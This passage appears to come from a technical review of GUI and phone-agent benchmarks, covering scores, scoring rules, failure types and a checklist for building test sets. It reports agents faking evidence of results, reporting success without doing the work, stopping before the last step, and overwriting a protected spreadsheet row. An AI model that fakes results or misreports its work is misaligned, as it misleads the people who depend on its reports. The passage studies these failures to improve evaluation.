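*MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a phone agent can use what its owner did earlier. Its 118 tasks have deliberately vague instructions, such as a request to change the time of the group meeting. The agent has to learn from the owner's history that the meeting on 7 May should move to 4 p.m. on 6 May. The 29 recorded histories are 100 to 800 steps long and cover more than 30 apps. The people who made them left activities unfinished and returned to them later, and one history has 179 switches between apps.

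These interruptions occur in the user's history. The agent turns that history into notes, then looks up what it needs and carries out one task from start to finish. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can piece together a user's interrupted activity, but not whether it can resume an interrupted task of its own.

Without the history, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 25.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 23.7% without the history, 67.0% with a running summary of it and 73.7% with AppMem, the team's own method. AppMem organizes its notes by app and marks each activity as ongoing or finished. When the user returns to an unfinished activity, it updates the existing note instead of starting another. With GPT-5.5, nearly all of AppMem's advantage over the summary came from the longer histories, where the model completed 34 of 47 tasks with AppMem and 27 with the summary. On the shorter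 ones, it completed 53 of 71 with AppMem and 52 with the summary.

An agent can also succeed by searching every app for the missing fact. The benchmark therefore has a second score that weights each success by the person's number of steps divided by the agent's, capped at 1. If a person needs 10 steps and the agent takes 25, the success counts as 0.4. On this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 15.7% without the history and 66.9% with AppMem.

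Small models trained specifically for GUI work gained little from the running summary. MAI-UI-8B, for example, rose only from 5.1% to 6.8%. Liu, Lu and colleagues suggest that GUI training weakens a model's ability to process long text. Model size could matter just as much, since Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size, reached only 10.2% with the summary. With AppMem's shorter, better organised notes, MAI-UI-8B reached 22.0% and overtook Qwen3-VL-8B. These results are a reason to keep written guidance short for a small agent.

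### Work that alternates between the screen and the command line

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 tasks from eight fields, including document processing, games and design. Each task requires both a graphical interface and typed commands or code. In one, a dashboard shows that a web server is returning errors. The agent has to edit the server's configuration file, then check the dashboard again to see whether the errors have stopped. The best runs used a median of 76 tool calls and switched between the screen and the command line 16 times.

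Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 41.2%, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. Changing the harness to OpenAI's Codex CLI lowered its score to 13.2%. No model scored above 1.8% with only the screen tools or above 3.5% with only the command line. These results are from June 2026, and the models have since been replaced.

An agent may not need separate screen tools, though. GPT-5.5 typed a command to take screenshots more than twice as often as it used the screenshot tool. *CUAWright* (2026) later gave GPT-5.5 only a terminal tool for the whole benchmark and reports high performance.

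Because the final files can be misleading, a separate model judges each task from the files, screenshots and log. It scores what the agent delivered and eight aspects of how the agent worked. The final score is the lower of the delivery score and the average of the eight, and a task passes at 0.8. An agent that fakes evidence, for example by drawing a picture of a result instead of producing the result, scores zero. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks when the judge saw only the final files, but 33.3% when the judge also had access to the log.

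The judge could introduce errors. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which follows the standard protocol, uses Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. If the original tests did too, the top-scoring model graded its own work, and it would be useful to check the scores with a second judge from another developer.

### Long workflows that change partway through

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes the 108-task benchmark whose recent scores appear earlier. Its tasks involve 31 simulated websites, such as a bank, an email service and a team chat, along with ordinary desktop programs. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. In 10 tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In six, the agent should ask a simulated user for information it can't find. In another six, the screen keeps changing, for example because a pop-up moves around.

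In a purchase-order task, a message in the team chat replaces one of the original rules while the agent is working on a different request. A second message then corrects the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. Agents often noticed such messages too late or didn't revise decisions they had already made. With the moving pop-up, the agent saw the close button and chose the correct position, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

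In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. No model completed a task estimated to take a person more than 163 minutes. Newer models have since scored considerably higher.

Running such a test repeatedly is expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark. A different harness can reduce the cost. At the same prices, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.70 per task in *CUAWright* and $13.90 in the official leaderboard's set-up.

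### How OSWorkerBench works

OSWorkerBench, the benchmark in *UI-Mate*, has 100 office tasks across 41 applications. Many of the applications are simulated versions of commercial products, and Slack appears in 65 tasks. All but one task require at least two applications, and the average is 3.26 per task.

The team generated each task from an occupation, a set of applications and a list of functions that worked in those applications. At least one step had to depend on information from another application. In one task, the agent finds the chosen job candidate in a recruitment program, checks a calendar for a free time, emails an invitation and posts the confirmed schedule in Slack. The team made tasks harder by adding applications, decisions, irrelevant records and hard-to-find functions.

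A coding agent then wrote the instruction, starting data and checker for each task. Most checkers compare the final contents of the applications with the starting contents, using about five checkpoints. The team tested the checkers on correct results and on deliberately faulty ones, such as a wrong value, the wrong branch of a procedure or an unwanted change. People reviewed the tasks and compared the scores with real agent runs.

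Some tasks are labeled Long-Memory, Multi-App, or both. The 67 Long-Memory tasks require the agent to find a value and use it after other work, or to keep track of several constraints and unfinished items. The 49 Multi-App tasks involve at least three applications and require the agent to move a substantial amount of changing information between applications. The team assigned the labels without looking at any model's score.

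These are the results with the instruction alone and a limit of 200 steps. The column for the other 33 tasks follows from the published figures:

| Model | Progress (%) | Success, all 100 (%) | Long-Memory, 67 (%) | Other 33 (%) | Multi-App, 49 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.7 | 71.0 | 67.2 | 78.8 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 75.8 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5 | 55.0 | 50.7 | 63.6 | 42.9 |
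| UI-Mate-27B | 76.9 | 41.0 | 32.8 | 57.6 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.4 | 40.7 | 25.4 | 71.7 | 18.4 |
| UI-Mate-9B | 66.6 | 34.0 | 25.4 | 51.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.4 | 23.3 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 7.5 |

Every model did worse on Long-Memory tasks than on the others. UI-Mate-27B and Kimi K2.6 have almost the same overall success rate, but UI-Mate-27B did better on the Long-Memory tasks and Kimi K2.6 did better on the rest. Each difference is about five tasks, so it could be due to chance. If the differences are real, UI-Mate-27B's training, or having its earlier reasoning in the input, helped it mainly to keep track of information.

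### What the gap between progress and success shows

UI-Mate-27B's progress score is 35.9 points higher than its success rate. *UI-Mate* describes late omissions that explain some failures, but the scores suggest that many failed runs had other errors too. The 41 successful tasks contribute 41 points to the progress score, so the other 59 must average about 61% to contribute the remaining 35.9. That would be about three out of five equally weighted checkpoints. The average may combine near misses with runs that went wrong early. Some checkpoints also depend on earlier ones, so a single mistake can make a run miss several.

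The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 57% for its failed tasks. Its gap is smaller, at 16.7 points, because it failed fewer tasks, not because its failures came closer to success. A small gap therefore doesn't show that an agent's failed runs nearly succeeded. To judge that, a builder would need to look at the scores of those runs directly.

The number of checkpoints also affects the gap. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each checkpoint, independently of the others. Its progress score will be about 95% on any task, but it will fully complete 77% of tasks with five checkpoints and only 25% of tasks with 27. This is one reason agents can have high partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 and still leave most tasks unfinished.

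A partial-credit score can be much higher than the share of tasks completed in full, and the two are easy to confuse. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, interprets a score of 73% for an agent called Sai as meaning that about three quarters of tasks would need no human help, which would follow only if 73% were the share completed in full. A task that is 77% complete also saves less than 77% of the work, because somebody has to find out what is missing, often after the agent has reported that it finished.

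A partial score can also be lower than the success rate. Dong's OSWorld-Pro benchmark scores more than 2,800 intermediate goals in over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. This may be because an agent can reach the right result while skipping some of the listed goals. Checkpoints on the final state avoid that problem, but intermediate goals are better for finding where a run went wrong.

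### Seven cases that ordinary tests leave out

A **wrong number of repetitions** is the easiest error to find. In the log, the agent processes three customer records and moves on, although five on the list qualified. A recording of the same task helps by showing that the steps repeat, but it can mislead the agent if it has a different number of records, as in the earlier example with sales leads.

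An **untaken branch** is harder to spot because the evidence is a missing action. Suppose the recorded purchase was small enough to need no approval, but the new one is over the limit. The log shows that the amount was on the screen but the agent never opened the approval form. The recording is misleading because every step in it still works. The builder can also record the other branch, or add a written condition to the workflow.

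An agent can perform the right action on the wrong object and still leave a log that looks correct. The Godot agent changed a copy of the fox instead of the template, and in OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet instead of adding new rows. A line such as "enter the amount and save" doesn't reveal this kind of mistake, so the log should also record the file path, window title or record number. A demonstration helps if it includes opening the correct object and names it clearly, but a vague description that fits both objects can make the mistake more likely.

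When an agent **forgets a value between applications**, the log has the correct value on an early screen or in the agent's reasoning, then a wrong or empty field many turns later. If the correct value never appeared, the agent instead failed to find or read it. *UI-Mate* describes a run in which Kimi K2.6 completed most of a job in five applications but didn't save the required dates. A demonstration can show when a value will be needed, and a builder can add a step telling the agent to note it down. But if the workflow still contains the old task's value, the agent may copy that instead.

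If the agent **omits the last step**, the log ends with a report that the work is done but shows no save, submission or message before it. Stopping too early accounted for 18.0% of the failures that Li, Zhou and colleagues classified. A demonstration should help a lot because it gives the agent a checklist. But it can mislead the agent if the person stopped recording before sending the message or used a program that saves automatically.

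A **non-default starting state** might be a calendar open on the wrong month or a half-filled event form. WorldGUI, a desktop benchmark, tests this by starting the same tasks from different states. In the log, the agent begins as if the app were in its usual state, so it might click "Create" again and leave a duplicate event. Most recordings start from a clean screen and don't show how to get back to one. If the agent checks the completion criteria before acting, it can skip whatever is already done. ChainWorld also tests this to some extent, since each later task starts in the state the earlier ones left.

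An agent given an impossible task, such as booking a room that isn't in the booking system, should stop and explain why it can't be done. WindowsWorld, a benchmark for Windows agents, includes impossible tasks. In the log of a bad run, the agent keeps retrying, substitutes something nobody asked for, or reports success without a result to match. WeaveBench allowed agents to honestly skip anything they couldn't produce, but faked results and similar shortcuts still made up 35.2% of the classified failures.

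A recording of a successful booking could encourage an agent to keep trying when a task is impossible, though there is little evidence either way. UI-Mate excluded impossible tasks from its OSWorld test with demonstrations and removed the need to ask the user a question from its visa example. Asking can make an apparently impossible task possible. On MemU-Bench, Qwen3.5-397B completed 13.6% of tasks without the history and 39.0% when it could ask the user for rough clues. A builder could therefore record what a person does when information is missing, including the question they ask.

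### Which benchmarks can test demonstrations

Only OSWorkerBench supplies demonstrations for a direct comparison of the same task with and without one. The others contain recorded material that serves different purposes:

| Benchmark | Recorded material | How the benchmark uses it |
|---|---|---|
| ChainWorld | None | – |
| RealWebAssist | A human operator's clicks | To score the agent, with recent steps as context |
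| MemU-Bench | The user's phone history | The agent turns it into notes before the task |
| WeaveBench | An expert's run of each task | The judge uses it as a reference |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Instructions to follow in 22 tasks | Part of the task itself |
| OSWorkerBench | 33 same-task and 45 related-task demonstrations | The agent attempts the task with and without one |

ChainWorld and WeaveBench can show where agents need help, but their published results don't show whether demonstrations would help. A researcher could turn WeaveBench's expert runs into demonstrations, but each run solves the test task itself. This would therefore measure how well an agent follows an example, not whether it can apply a procedure to a different task.

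MemU-Bench compares runs with and without a recorded history. The history mostly gives the agent facts, such as a phone number or the time of a meeting, so the large improvement isn't evidence that the agent learned a procedure. In OSWorld 2.0, the written instructions are part of the task and there is no matching version without them, so a high score shows that an agent can follow a document, but not how much the document helped.

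The OSWorkerBench results already described come from demonstrations of the same task. The benchmark's 45 demonstrations of related tasks could be used to test whether a procedure transfers to different records and conditions, but the only result so far comes from the ten-task pilot.

None of these benchmarks tests demonstrations when one job interrupts another. UI-Mate keeps one workflow and one pointer to the current subtask. If a user broke off an expenses claim to schedule a meeting, the harness would need a second workflow with its own pointer, then have to restore the first. Otherwise the agent might receive steps for the expenses claim while the calendar was open. UI-Mate's training on unrelated workflows might help it ignore those steps, but nobody has measured this for interrupted work.

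### A checklist for building a test set

1. **Start with real jobs.** Choose about eight jobs that people in the office do regularly, and write an ordinary version of each that a person can complete from the instruction and the files provided.

2. **Change one thing at a time.** For each job, make versions with more and fewer items than the recording, a different branch, a similar-looking wrong object and an unusual starting state. If a version changes several things at once, a failure won't reveal its cause.

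3. **Make the agent remember something.** Put a necessary value in one application and require it in another after more turns than the agent's screenshot history covers. For UI-Mate's long runs, which kept five screenshots, that means at least six turns.

4. **Pair each impossible task with a possible one.** Otherwise an agent that always gives up will get full marks on the impossible tasks. Include some tasks in which the missing information is available if the agent asks.

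5. **Chain and interrupt the same tasks.** Run each task alone, then after another task, then with an interruption halfway through. Add a message that changes the requirements after the agent has acted on the old ones. Using the same tasks throughout shows how much harder each condition makes them.

6. **Check the whole result.** The checker should look for damage to other records as well as the required changes. After a chain, it should check the earlier tasks again. Test it on the untouched starting state, a correct result and several results with deliberate mistakes.

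7. **Read some of the logs.** Look at successes as well as failures, because an agent can fake a result. Of the failure verdicts that Qian audited, 10.7% came from checkers that rejected a valid result and 4.7% from broken tasks.

8. **Compare several kinds of help.** Run each task with no demonstration, a same-task demonstration, a related one, an unrelated one, and a written tip containing the same information as the recording. Keep everything else the same, and make the step limit high enough for a careful agent to finish.

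9. **Report more than one average.** Give the success rate and progress score for each type of case, along with the number of tasks that got worse with a demonstration. Eight jobs with seven versions each make 56 tests, but the versions of one job are related, so the error calculation should resample whole jobs.

10. **Keep some jobs back.** Don't use them to write prompts, edit workflows or choose training data. Test on them once the system is otherwise finished, and replace them if their results lead to further changes.
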